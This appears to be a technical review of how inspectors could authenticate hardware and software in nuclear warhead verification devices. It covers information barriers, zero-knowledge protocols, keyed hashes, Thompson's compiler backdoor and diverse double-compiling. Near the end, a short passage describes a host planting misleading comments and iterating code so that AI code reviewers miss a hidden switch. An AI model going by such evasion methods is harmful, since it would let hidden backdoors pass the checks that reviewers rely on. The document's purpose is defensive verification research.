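The Red Pitaya device keeps a running total of the counts in each spectrum, from low to high energy, and finds the largest gap between the two totals as a fraction of all counts. This gap averaged 0.004 for valid items and 0.016 for invalid ones, with a spread of 0.003 for both. Kütt and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.010 reliably separated the two groups. If the spread is one standard deviation, the threshold is only two standard deviations from either average, so a much longer trial would probably produce a few errors.

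The 6502 device sorts the counts into twelve broad energy bands and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in band i for the inspected item and Tᵢ is the count in the template. Random variation in the counts would by itself give a value of about 11. Kütt and Glaser set the threshold at 100 for the demonstration, and the valid and invalid items fell clearly on either side. In a real inspection the parties would have to negotiate the threshold, because two genuine warheads of the same type can differ in age and manufacture. A looser threshold would also give a host more room for an imitation.

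The trials show that very modest electronics can record and compare gamma-ray spectra. Kütt and Glaser found the 6502 device's spectra essentially identical to those from a modern commercial system. Neither trial used plutonium or included an opponent trying to match the template.

The two devices differ most in how much an inspector would have to examine. Kütt and colleagues published the Red Pitaya device's software and the design of their own circuit board, but the manufacturer has not fully published the design of the Red Pitaya. Kütt and colleagues intended the device as a cheap platform for experiments and did not propose it for real inspections. The other device's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and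 Glaser suggest that perhaps no other microprocessor is better understood at this level.

### Whether an old chip predates the motive to subvert it

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such an old processor. It has so little computing power that a hidden switch would be extremely difficult to implement, and no chipmaker in the 1970s could plausibly have prepared one to defeat an information barrier that did not yet exist.

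A switch can be very small, which weakens the first reason. A few instructions that force a green light would fit easily into a 4,000-byte program. The inspector's main advantage is that a person can read all 4,000 bytes and compare the processor's behaviour with that of the published copies.

The second reason is strong for a chip that really is old. The processor in the prototype dates from the early 1980s, several years before Brookhaven began work on CIVET. But the inspector has to trust an individual chip, which may be much newer than its design. The 6502's current manufacturer estimates that total output may have reached ten billion, and the chip is still in production, so one marked with the familiar name could have been made last year.

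A chip's markings are poor evidence of its age. The PNNL guidelines require the original manufacturer's name and part number because some companies change them. Someone who buys vintage chips from a dealer may therefore get a relabelled later version, which might be harmless but would lack the protection that age provides.

A deliberate substitute is a more serious problem. An inspector can learn from the published circuit exactly what a genuine 6502 should contain, but a host can also build an imitation from it. Modern factories can fit millions of transistors into the area that the 6502's 4,237 once occupied, so the imitation could behave exactly like the original in every test and still have plenty of room for a concealed function.

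Kütt told Princeton Engineering in 2019, in an article titled *Vintage Apple computer system*, that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit". Checking a particular chip this way would require looking inside it. Kütt and Glaser planned to test high-resolution X-ray microscopy for this, and also considered confirming the age or origin of the parts directly, but their prototype included neither check. Without one, the argument from age depends on knowing who has had the chip since it was made. Under Brotz's definition, an Apple IIe that has always been in the host's sole possession is host-supplied equipment, regardless of its age.

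The rest of the device needs authenticating too. Kütt and Glaser designed two new cards for the Apple IIe, one to supply high voltage and one to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. Every measurement passes through the second card before it reaches the 6502, so a hidden switch there could feed false data to an authentic processor. They published the circuits of both cards, but the high-voltage card contains a ready-made commercial module, which they say separate components could replace. They also suggest building a single-purpose computer with only a 6502 and a few memory chips, and perhaps storing the program and the template on punched cards so that anyone could see what was stored.

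The electronics can be this simple partly because the device never calculates an isotope ratio or a mass. But the inspector must be sure the template came from a genuine warhead. Kütt and Glaser suggest drawing a warhead at random from its delivery system while the inspector watches. Because the template contains the host's secrets, the parties must then store it securely, a requirement Kütt and Glaser consider a fundamental disadvantage of template systems.

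## Dividing a device so that neither side has to trust the other's part

A template has to stay secret for the host's sake, but the inspector needs to know that nobody has altered it since the reference measurement. Sandia built a machine around 2001 to meet both requirements. *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, by Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, describes two small computers in one welded case, only one of which handles the host's secrets. The version Sandia demonstrated in 1997 ran on a laptop that an inspector could not easily examine.

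### How TRIS works

The machine, TRIS for short, has a "red" computer that receives the gamma-ray spectrum and a "black" computer that runs a keypad and a four-line display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they exchange signals only as light through pinholes in the plate. During a measurement, these signals are whole numbers. The black computer displays the message assigned to each number in a fixed list, so a spectrum should never reach the display.

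A complete check has five steps:

1. The inspector scans the case with an eddy-current probe for about ten minutes. The random crystal pattern in the welds identifies the individual case, and the scan can also reveal holes that the eye would miss.
2. The inspector checks the firmware in both computers with a keyed hash, a short code calculated from the whole program and a number that the inspector enters.
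3. Host and inspector each supply a secret random number on a small memory device. TRIS combines the two to make a private key for signing templates and a public key for checking the signatures. Neither party can work out the private key from its own number.
4. TRIS measures a reference item, reduces the spectrum to counts in 17 energy bands, signs the result and stores it on a memory device connected to the red computer. The private key disappears when the power goes off.
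5. To check another item, the red computer verifies the template's signature, measures the item and compares the two sets of counts. It confirms the item if the average squared difference is less than four times what normal variation would produce.

The firmware check and the public key require longer messages to cross the plate, but only before the red computer reads anything classified. The random numbers must also cross, because they enter on the black side and the red computer uses them to make the key. Seager and colleagues leave the random numbers out of their list of exceptions.

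| Feature | Whom it mainly reassures | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Steel plate and optical links | Host | Secrets escaping by radio or through shared wiring |
| Fixed list of messages | Host | Secrets reaching the display |
| Key made from both parties' numbers | Inspector | A substitute template with a valid signature |
| Firmware check | Inspector | A changed program |
| Welded case | Both | Radio leaks, for the host; undetected opening, for the inspector |

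The division between red and black protects the host much more than the inspector. The host supplies both computers, and if the red one wrongly confirms an imitation, the black one will display the confirmation. The template's signature can be trusted only if the red computer that makes it can be trusted, since a compromised one could ignore the inspector's random number. TRIS also relied on a commercial analyser outside the case to turn the detector's pulses into a spectrum. Sandia planned to replace the analyser with a simpler board inside the case.

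### The Russian alternative

VNIITF evaluated the Sandia processor and then designed its own. Each TRIS computer contained three commercial cards in PC-104 format, a standard for small industrial computers. Kryukov and colleagues ruled out such cards because the circuit boards have inner layers that an inspector cannot see, the main chips hide the connections underneath them, and the cards need an operating system. VNIITF wanted two-layer boards of its own design and a small program in assembly language, in which each line is one processor instruction. Tolk, who had worked on TRIS, co-authored the Russian paper, so the objection to commercial cards was probably more than national preference.

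The two laboratories also chose opposite kinds of case. VNIITF wanted one that comes apart so that an inspector can see the modules and test them in place, whereas a welded case gives better evidence that nobody has been inside since the last scan. A case that comes apart is also harder to shield, so the design adds conductive gaskets. It also includes sensors that wipe the memory if anyone opens the case during a measurement.

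Kryukov and colleagues noticed that calculation time could reveal something about the plutonium's isotopic composition, so their processor waits for a fixed interval before showing a result. They decided against noise generators to jam hidden signals, because an extra transmitter would make both parties trust the equipment less. They thought programmable logic would be best suited to the main chip's task but would take a long time to develop. They preferred a digital signal processor, which is specialised for numerical work, to a general-purpose processor. Their paper gives requirements and a design but no test results.

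### Host hardware with inspector firmware

Sandia later looked for ways to limit what an untrusted processor could do. In the modular design of Polack and colleagues, data flows one way, from the detector through electronics that sort the pulses into a small number of bins, then to the processor and the display. The processor cannot send commands back, so a hidden switch in it cannot change how the detector behaves. They suggest that the parties could supply alternating modules, so that each side controls what enters and leaves the other's modules. But the processor still calculates the answer, so a hidden switch in it could make the device show a green light instead of a red one.

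Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) replaced the processor with an FPGA in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*. The FPGA can serve several kinds of instrument without many of a microprocessor's unneeded functions. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) divided the red side itself, with the host supplying its hardware and the inspector supplying its firmware. Each party also brings its own black side, and the red side communicates with both.

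| Part | Supplier | What the supplier would have to do to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Red hardware | Host | Build in a circuit that changes the result of the inspector's program |
| Red firmware | Inspector | Hide secret data in the permitted output, and get this past the host's review |
| Host's black side | Host | Display a false result, which the inspector's black side would contradict |
| Inspector's black side | Inspector | Extract secrets from the agreed result, the only data it should receive |

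The host can no longer hide a switch in the program, because the inspector wrote it, and altering the host's own display would not help. The host has to put a trojan in the red hardware, which is harder if the trojan must find and change one particular calculation inside someone else's program. But the host will want to read that program before it runs near a warhead, and could use the time to adapt the hardware. The parties could reduce this risk by sealing the hardware before the inspector hands over the program, or by having the host approve several versions from which the inspector draws one.

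A simpler trojan might not need to interpret the program. It could replace "fail" with "pass" in the outgoing message, and both black sides would then show the same false result. The inspector's program could protect the message with a secret code, but the host would be reluctant to release a code it could not read, since the code might carry warhead data. The detector also needs separate authentication, because even untampered hardware and firmware would process a false signal from it as real.

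### Who has the last private access

Supplying parts separately leaves open who may examine each part last. In the Los Alamos proposal for joint supply, MacArthur and colleagues avoid that choice by controlling when each side has access. The host has its last private access when it certifies the copies, before a draw determines which one will measure the warhead. After the draw, the inspector gets its last private access, to a different copy.

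MacArthur and colleagues also compared what each side wants from the design and found the two lists nearly identical. Both sides want a simple, modular, fully documented device with as few functions as possible, and neither wants it to contain a "black box" that only the other understands. This suggests that the conflict is mainly about access to the finished machine. The team acknowledged that how random selection would work in practice was poorly understood, and that they knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow on its site.

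### The case for inspector supply

In both TRIS and Sandia's 2024 design, the host supplies the hardware that handles its secrets. Seager and colleagues base this arrangement on the priority given to protecting classified information. The Sandia physicist Peter Marleau (2015) gives a practical reason in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*. A host has to worry about malicious firmware, he writes, and will want to own and thoroughly vet any digital computer involved.

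Philippe, Barak and Glaser suspect, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, that it is harder for an inspector to check a machine supplied by the host than for the host to check one supplied by the inspector. In both cases, the examination takes place somewhere the host controls. The inspector may even have to use the host's tools, while the host has its own laboratories and as much time as it likes. The difference is greatest after the measurement, when the host can take the inspector's machine apart but the inspector can no longer touch the host's.

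They therefore propose a machine that the parties use only once. The inspector brings it. With the inspector present, the host takes custody of the machine, runs calibration tests, measures its items and commits to the results, so that it cannot change them later. The host then owns the machine and may test it to destruction. It releases the results only when it is convinced that the machine worked as claimed. The host might still supply simple analogue parts, such as detector crystals, that the inspector could check afterwards.

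A shielded enclosure blocks radio signals, so the main remaining leak is through the results. A rigged machine could test for something other than what was agreed, or encode a secret in a sequence of passes and fails. Twenty pass-or-fail results could distinguish about a million possibilities. But a host with genuine warheads expects every item to pass, so it should notice an odd sequence before releasing the results.

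Philippe and colleagues have a good argument about access, but their procedure is demanding for the host, which must let a foreign machine measure a warhead before taking that machine apart. The inspector needs a new machine for each inspection. The host could also refuse to release an unwelcome result by claiming that the machine looked suspicious, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what a refusal means.

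### Measuring without recording the secret

The choice of supplier would matter less if the equipment never held a secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic procedure for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Philippe and colleagues explain the idea with two sealed films that the host has already exposed with the negative of object A. The inspector decides at random which film goes with A and which with B, and both objects are then radiographed. If each object matches its negative, both films come out plain grey. If the host has prepared a special negative for a fake B, there is only an even chance that the inspector will pair the two. If the inspector compares 25 items with A, using 26 negatives, a single fake has one chance in 26 of being paired with its own negative, so the inspector has a 96% chance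 of catching it. In an experiment, the Princeton group replaced the film with non-electronic neutron detectors, which leave much less room for a hidden switch.

The host still has to prepare the negatives in secret. In Sandia Lab News' *Overcoming the trust barrier in NW verification measurements* (2017), Marleau objects that the inspector loses so much control of the process that the result becomes difficult to trust. In his 2015 slides, he asks how the inspector would know that a relevant measurement had taken place. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) summarises a September 2014 exercise at which a Sandia panel reviewed the proposal. In related slides, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) judged that the result was zero-knowledge but the procedure less so, and that the inspector's last-minute choice increased confidence.

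Marleau's group then built CONFIDANTE, which compares two objects directly and needs no prepared negative. *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2018) describes a neutron detector inside a rotating plastic cylinder with a pattern of openings. The pattern on one half is the inverse of the pattern on the other, so when the cylinder blocks neutrons from part of one object, it lets through neutrons from the same part of the opposite object. If the two objects are identical, the total neutron count stays constant apart from random variation.

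They tested it on hemispherical shells of plutonium dioxide at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. With a matching pair, 25 hours of data were consistent with a constant rate, since chance alone would produce a deviation at least as large about 17% of the time. After they turned one shell by 90 degrees, 15 hours of data were enough to reject a constant rate. The mismatched pair also produced an image showing where the shells differed, so a slight misalignment of real warheads could reveal their outlines. Not recording the cylinder's angle prevents anyone from reconstructing such an image.

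Because a match leaves only noise, the host could let the inspector control the detector and examine it before, during and after the measurement, which would greatly help authentication. But if the host supplied the electronics, a hidden switch could fake a match just by generating steady random counts. The prototype used a commercial digitiser and a laptop, and either could contain such a switch. The inspector could guard against this by supplying the electronics or by including a pair that should fail, which Marleau had raised as a possibility in 2015. Two identical fakes would still match each other, so at least one object has to be a warhead that the inspector already trusts. Marleau and colleagues point out that once the parties have such a warhead, confidence in it extends to every item they have compared with it, including earlier ones.

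A newer version raises an alarm when the neutron count falls outside set limits. After twenty laboratory trials, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues concluded in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025) that alarm rates were high enough to encourage compliance, a standard based on deterrence rather than certain detection.

TRIS could also work without recording the warhead's true spectrum. Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, suggests that the host disguise the spectrum by placing extra radioactive sources near the warhead or a closed container of material in front of it. The same sources or container must be present for every later comparison. The inspector would check the sources with a Geiger counter and limit the container's size so that the disguise did not overwhelm the warhead's signal.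 The sources weaken with time, which could make TRIS reject a genuine item, and Hamel had not yet studied whether the method was feasible.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has instead tried to make it safer for a machine to hold the secret briefly. The laboratory's *‘SAFE’ technology protects data from theft and accidental distribution* (2024) attributes the old, simple electronics in treaty instruments to the emphasis on preventing leaks. The Secure, Automatic, Failsafe Eraser (SAFE) uses a modern microcontroller or FPGA whose memory erases itself if the power fails or someone tampers with the device. Strebe's *SAFE* (2024) reports that the laboratory has designed and demonstrated it.

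SAFE mainly addresses the host's concern. A more capable chip allows better analysis, but it also gives the inspector more to authenticate, and erasure removes data that might have shown how a false result arose. SAFE would help the inspector more if the host trusted the erasure enough to hand over the machine after it had measured a warhead, because the inspector could then take apart the unit that gave the green light instead of a duplicate.

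## Checking that the software in the device is the software that was reviewed

The inspector can read the host's program or supply its own, as in Sandia's 2024 design, but either is useful only if the same program runs in the machine. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates the source code that people write into a binary, the instructions that the processor follows. Someone then loads the binary into a memory chip. The host could change the program at any of these points without altering the source code that the inspector read.

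| Link in the chain | Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reading, automated tools, formal proof | The program as written does what the parties agreed | A well-disguised feature, or a gap in the agreed requirements |
| Compiler | Diverse double-compiling | The compiler's binary matches the compiler's source | Something harmful in that source |
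| Binary | Independent rebuild | The reviewed source and the named compiler produce this binary | A backdoor in the compiler |
| Memory chip | Direct readout or keyed hash | The chip holds this binary | Hardware that runs something else |

Brotz distinguishes two ways of checking a link: exact comparison and functional comparison. An exact comparison checks a binary bit by bit against a trusted "golden copy" and leaves very little doubt. But someone must first use a functional comparison to establish that the golden copy does what the source code says and nothing more. Functional comparison is harder because different compilers and settings turn the same source into different binaries, and in many cases the tools do not exist yet. Brotz suggests testing each new tool in blind trials, in which one organisation modifies designs and another tries to spot the changes.

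Source and binary can differ even when nobody is cheating. *Strengthening Software Authentication with the ROSE Software Suite* (White, 2006) gives the example of a function in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that stored a password and then overwrote it with zeros. The compiler removed the overwriting step to make the program faster, so the password stayed in memory. In an information barrier, the same optimisation could leave weapon data in memory after the machine should have erased it.

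### Why a suspect computer's own hash proves nothing

The most direct way to check that the device contains the reviewed software is to remove the memory chip and read it with the inspector's own equipment. If the host does not allow this, or the chip is soldered in place, the inspector has only the device's keypad and display to work with, and usually not much time.

A hash function reduces a large amount of data to a short code that is easy to compare. *Implementation of the AES as a Hash Function* (Hansen, Bass and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this by adding up the character codes of the name JEREMY to get 460. The same letters in any other order also give 460, so a real hash function mixes the data much more thoroughly. A good one makes it infeasible to construct a different program with the same hash.

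Checking the software's hash does not help if the suspect computer calculates it. Tolk (2007), in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*, points out that a compromised computer will display the value the inspector expects. The correct hash is a short number, which the host can store in the machine in advance. A digital signature on the software has the same weakness, because the suspect computer also reports whether the signature is valid.

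Tolk's solution is a keyed hash, as in TRIS. The inspector enters the same random key into the suspect machine and into a trusted machine loaded with the reviewed software, then compares the two results. A 128-bit key has more than 10³⁸ possible values, so the host cannot compute the answers in advance. The suspect machine can produce the right result only by hashing the correct program after it receives the key. Tolk had proposed the method in the 1990s, in *Verification of operating software for cooperative monitoring applications*, as an improvement on loading software from trusted disks. Hosts can also use the method to confirm that the machine still runs the program they certified.

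PNNL built a working tool for this purpose. It reads the computer's memory 16 bytes at a time and encrypts each block, using the result as the key for the next one. A change anywhere in the memory therefore alters every later result, including the final code shown on the screen, which the inspector copies onto paper or memorises.

### What the keyed hash assumes

A correct answer shows that the machine had access to the correct program. The inspector wants to conclude that the machine contains nothing else, and that conclusion requires several further assumptions.

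One condition for trusting a hash that the machine calculates itself is that the machine has no spare memory. Suppose a host has changed 200 bytes of a one-megabyte program. The machine could run the changed version and substitute the original bytes whenever it calculates a hash, using only enough extra space for those 200 bytes and a short substitution routine. The PNNL guidelines' rule against extra memory makes this harder. The inspector can also fill every unused location with random data and include it in the hash, so that any hidden code or data would have to overwrite something the hash covers. However, the host may still be able to free up space by compressing the genuine program.

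The machine must also be cut off from outside help, because another computer that holds a clean copy could calculate the answer for it. Shielding and a careful search for unexpected connections reduce this risk. Timing the calculation may help detect both outside help and substitutions, since messages and substitutions take time, but a processor faster than its markings suggest could hide the delay.

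Some memory has to change while a computer runs. Hansen and colleagues' tool replaces the changing values with a constant or skips them, so the hash cannot reveal anything placed in that memory. Someone has to map the memory beforehand and decide which parts should stay the same, and that map needs as much scrutiny as the program.

Finally, the device has to run the program it stores. According to a Carnegie Mellon patent, *Verifying integrity and guaranteeing execution of code on untrusted computer platform*, a memory check can show that the stored code is unmodified but cannot guarantee that the correct code will execute. A hardware trojan could return the genuine bytes when the hash routine reads the memory and different bytes when the processor fetches instructions.

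Some voting machines use a different method. In VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation*, the machine signs a hash of its own software with a private key in a security chip and displays the result as a square barcode that anyone can check. This is much more convenient because it doesn't require a second machine. But the signature shows only that the key signed that hash. The user still has to trust the chip that holds the key and whatever calculated the hash, and an inspector has no reason to trust either in a device supplied by the host.

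### Thompson's compiler

Even if the device's software matches the golden copy perfectly, the compiler that produced that copy may be untrustworthy. The classic argument for this is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson.

Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so each version of the compiler has to compile the next. Thompson explains the consequence with a harmless example. To make a C compiler recognise a new symbol, \v, which stands for character number 11, programmers first write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new binary can translate \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but each new binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

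A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson added code to a compiler to detect the Unix login program and make it accept a password he knew. He then added code to detect the compiler's own source and insert both additions again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both additions from the source. Anyone who later compiled the clean source with the resulting binary got another compromised compiler. In a warhead monitor, the target could be the line that compares the mass with the threshold.

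Thompson actually planted such a compiler at Bell Labs. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victims saw nothing wrong even when they examined the machine code, because the compiler had also rigged the program that displayed it. A mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it, and the users eventually noticed and experimented until the backdoor stopped copying itself. Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was.

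He warned that an assembler, a loader or processor microcode could carry the same kind of backdoor, and that lower levels would be harder to check. VNIITF's preference for assembly language reduces the problem because an assembler is much simpler than a compiler, but the assembler still produces the binary and could insert a backdoor. If the program is as small as the 4,000 bytes in the Apple IIe prototype, the inspector can avoid the problem by reading the binary directly.

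### Diverse double-compiling

For larger programs, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test, based on an idea of Henry Spencer's, that uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. He describes it in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. The inspector has A's binary and what the host says is A's source code, and proceeds as follows:

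1. Compile A's source with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A's binary, bit by bit.

X's machine code will differ from A's, because T generates code in its own way. But X follows A's source, so it should translate any program exactly as an honest A would. Given A's source, it should therefore produce an exact copy of A. The file sizes below are invented.

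| | A is honest | A hides a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A's binary | 50,000 bytes | 50,400 bytes |
| A's source compiled with A | 50,000 bytes, same as A | 50,400 bytes, same as A |
| X, A's source compiled with T | 70,000 bytes | 70,000 bytes |
| Y, A's source compiled with X | 50,000 bytes, same as A | 50,000 bytes, different from A |

When compiler A compiles its own source code, the backdoor copies itself into the new binary, so comparing the two binaries does not reveal it. The backdoor cannot get into Y, because Y was made without using A's binary.

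For the test to work, T must be able to compile the language A's source is written in. A must produce the same output every time it compiles the same input, which most compilers do apart from details such as embedded dates. The inspector must also have the real source of A and of any different compiler that produced A's binary. T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as A's source does not trigger that code. The host would have great difficulty preparing for T, because the inspector can choose it after the host has delivered A or write a simple one for the test.

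Wheeler formally proved that the test works under these conditions and tried it on four compilers. These included GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, whose corruption the test detected. For arms control, the hardest condition to meet may be getting the compiler's source code. PNNL's guidelines called for copies of the host's compilers, but the test also requires their source code, which the makers of commercial compilers may refuse to release.

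Passing the test means only that A's binary matches A's source. The source could still contain malicious code, but reading it is now worthwhile. Reading GCC's source is a huge task, which is a good reason to choose a small compiler.

### Reproducible builds and bootstrapping

The host and the inspector can also each compile the reviewed source in their own laboratories and compare the binaries. These will match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same binary. Developers make a build reproducible by removing variable data such as dates and fixing the exact version of every tool. The check suits arms control because both sides can use it to answer the same question, and neither has to use the other's computers.

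A rebuild can reveal whether someone altered a program between the source and the finished file. Wheeler recommends it against attacks such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders inserted a backdoor while the company's systems were building the product. But if both laboratories use the same compromised compiler, they will get the same compromised binary. A backdoor in the source will also appear in both binaries. Settings loaded later, such as a detector's calibration or the agreed mass threshold, may not be part of the build.

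Bootstrapping avoids relying on an existing compiler. The builders start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source. They repeat this until they have a full compiler. No stage then depends on a large binary of unknown origin, although somebody still has to read the source for every stage.

GNU Mes, a small interpreter and C compiler, is used in an early stage of building GNU Guix, a complete operating system. It has helped halve the amount of unreadable binary code the Guix build starts with. Its developers also applied Wheeler's test, using three versions of GCC on three different systems and later a separate compiler, tcc. Every attempt produced an identical binary. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, because the three GCC versions are closely related and the systems shared many components.

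### Searching source code with ROSE

All these checks depend on someone judging the source code. White, who worked on authentication at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warned that misleading comments or deliberately obscure code can defeat even an expert reader. Programming competitions such as the Underhanded C contest have shown how innocent harmful code can look. To point human readers to suspicious passages, White proposed adapting ROSE, a set of compiler tools that Livermore had developed for scientific programs of a million lines or more.

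ROSE converts a program into a tree that records its structure, and small programs called checkers search the tree for particular patterns. It can combine the trees of all the source files, because some tricks are invisible in any single file. In C++, two files can define the same item differently, and the order in which the build tool joins them determines which definition the program uses. Livermore researchers built a working exploit of this kind from five files and fewer than 60 lines of code. ROSE detected the exploit, which the compilers of the time had missed.

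In *Tools for Authentication*, White (2008) gives an example of a hidden switch that testing would miss: "Every Friday, pass the third container measured." To find it, a tool can trace everything in the program that depends on the clock. White also describes a more general method called slicing, in which a reviewer picks a variable, such as the one that controls the green light, and the tool finds every line that could affect it. In a monitor without a hidden switch, none of those lines should depend on the date.

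The number of checkers grew from about 125 in 2008 to more than 150 a year later, including about ten for binaries. White (2009), in *Using Rose and Compass for Authentication*, reports that source and binary checkers found mostly the same bad practices, but each found some the other missed. White also found it easy to write an incomplete checker. One demonstration checker looked for lists of choices with no instruction for unexpected values, but could not tell whether a list already covered every possible value.

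Most of the checkers look for bad programming practice, and a careful host can follow every rule and still hide a switch. White's figures give the number of checkers, not how many deliberate switches they would catch. White also wanted to keep the developer from knowing exactly how the inspector would examine the software, which is difficult if the tools are public. An inspector could keep some checkers private, but the host could not then use them to clean up its code beforehand.

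### Formal proof and its limits

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Suppose the parties have agreed that the light may turn green only if the calculated mass is at least 2 kg. A verification tool translates the program and this rule into logical statements, then searches for any input that would give a green light with a smaller mass. If it proves there is none, the rule holds even for a trigger as rare as the 64-bit key in Waksman's example.

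AWE, which designs Britain's nuclear warheads, has applied the approach to information barriers. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans 2015) describes one way formal methods could help verify software for the British-Norwegian project. It draws on SPARK, a restricted programming language suited to proof, and MALPAS, an automatic analysis tool. Both came from safety-critical fields such as aviation.

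Adoption of formal methods tools has been slow. PNNL was still looking for suitable tools in 2024, and *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (Whyatt, Powers and colleagues, 2024) lists ease of use and long-term support among the criteria. Long-term support matters because a treaty may last for decades. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) at the defence company BAE Systems describe the steep learning curve as a major obstacle in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, and argue that ordinary developers need useful results for little effort.

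A proof shows only that the program follows the stated rule. A program could follow the 2 kg rule and still give a red light for a genuine item or calculate the mass wrongly. The parties need further rules for those faults, and for anything else the program must not do. The proof also relies on a model of the computer. If the model leaves out a clock or an unused connector, the proof cannot exclude a trigger that uses it. A proof about the code also does not cover the detector.

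Most proofs are about source code, so they do not show that the compiler translated it correctly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *FUNPAC* project looked at whether a firmware supplier could send a proof with each update for the customer to check independently, which would suit an inspector well. It found that existing tools could not reliably match the parts of a binary to their purposes in the source.

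A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, closes much of this gap because it comes with a computer-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source specifies. But the compiler is itself a binary that another program produced, so Thompson's argument applies to it too. The inspector would still want independent builds of the compiler and of the small program that checks its proof.

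### What AI changes

AI models can now read source code and binaries far faster than human experts, and they can write formal proofs. This could make inspection much cheaper where labour is the main expense, such as reading the source of an operating system or compiler. AI helps most with proofs, because a small, separate checker can confirm each one, so neither party has to trust the model that wrote it. The inspector has no such guarantee when a model reads a program and reports nothing suspicious.

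The host can ask the same models to look for its hidden switch and keep rewriting the code until they no longer find it. It can also add comments that mislead a model, much as White feared they would mislead a person, although the inspector can remove the comments and rename the variables before the review. Publicly available models help the host most, because it can test its code on the same tools the inspector will use.

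White argued in 2006 that the parties should preserve the inspector's right to retest the software as new methods appear. This gives the inspector an advantage, because a host that hands over its source code today has to hide the switch from every model built during the life of the treaty. Finding the switch later would not undo a false green light, but the prospect of it could deter a host that expects to face consequences years afterwards. Retesting is much less useful if the inspector kept only the source, because no model can find a backdoor in the source if it existed only in the binary. The inspector therefore also needs to keep the binary, the compilers and a sample of the hardware.

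## Tests in which tampering was planted in inspection devices and software

How much protection random selection gives depends heavily on how often examiners recognise a subverted machine, and every software check misses some kinds of tampering. The most direct way to measure how often examiners detect tampering is to plant known changes in equipment or code and count how many they find.

### What the weapons laboratories have published

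The American and British weapons laboratories have published guidance, evaluation frameworks and paper assessments, but apparently no scored exercise in which one team hid circuits or code in a radiation instrument and another searched for them. That leaves no public figures for what share of such switches examiners found or how long they took. Researchers have run scored trials on chip designs, and four countries practised authentication together in a 2022 demonstration. The laboratories may have run tests and kept the results secret, since a list of what examiners missed would help a host cheat.

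Brotz comes closest to a plan for such an exercise. Examiners would compare a circuit board's layout with the list of connections it is supposed to contain. A colleague would have added or removed circuits in some layouts and left the others unmodified. Brotz would then calculate sensitivity, the share of unmodified layouts that the examiners accept, and specificity, the share of modified layouts that they reject. Specificity is the detection rate an inspector needs. Brotz expects both rates to vary with the complexity of the design and the type of modification, but gives no results. The processor framework from Sandia and AWE has no scores either. The two laboratories followed it with *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), which concentrates on host-supplied equipment.

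The inspectors' own attention needs testing too. Hauck and colleagues cite research on change blindness, the tendency to miss changes in an object one isn't paying attention to. Most people wrongly believe they would notice. An inspector's certainty that nobody swapped a component is therefore weak evidence, and an exercise could measure how weak by having the hosts swap a few components during a distraction. Hauck and colleagues wanted experts to give governments estimates of each method's effectiveness and cost that allow for human error and deception.

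In a different kind of test, a team of Sandia National Laboratories specialists attacked 35 information systems over two years at the owners' invitation. According to *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses*, a 2000 news release from the lab, they either broke in or devised a successful mock attack every time. Each group had three to eight members, worked for a week to five months, and used only publicly known methods, sometimes after telling the defenders exactly how and when it would attack.

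Sandia's team attacked computer networks, whereas a warhead monitor should have no network connection. The score measures how often the team got in, but an inspector needs to know how often an examiner would later find what attackers left behind. The result is still a warning about host custody, because a host that keeps the machine in its own building has better access than the team had.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Radiation Monitors* reports that the security company IOActive discovered a backdoor password that gave full control of a commercial monitor used to check people for radioactive contamination. IOActive also studied portal monitors and found so little security in them that it saw no need for further testing. Nobody had planted the password as a test, so the discovery cannot be used to estimate a detection rate, and it reveals little about how well examiners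 would detect tampering that a state had tried to hide.

### The Los Alamos assessment of 2001

In the 2001 laboratory document *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System*, Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson studied attribute machines in general (any detector behind an information barrier) on paper, although the title suggests a test with planted tampering. They asked whether such a machine could leak secrets to the inspector, but did not consider whether the host could fake a result.

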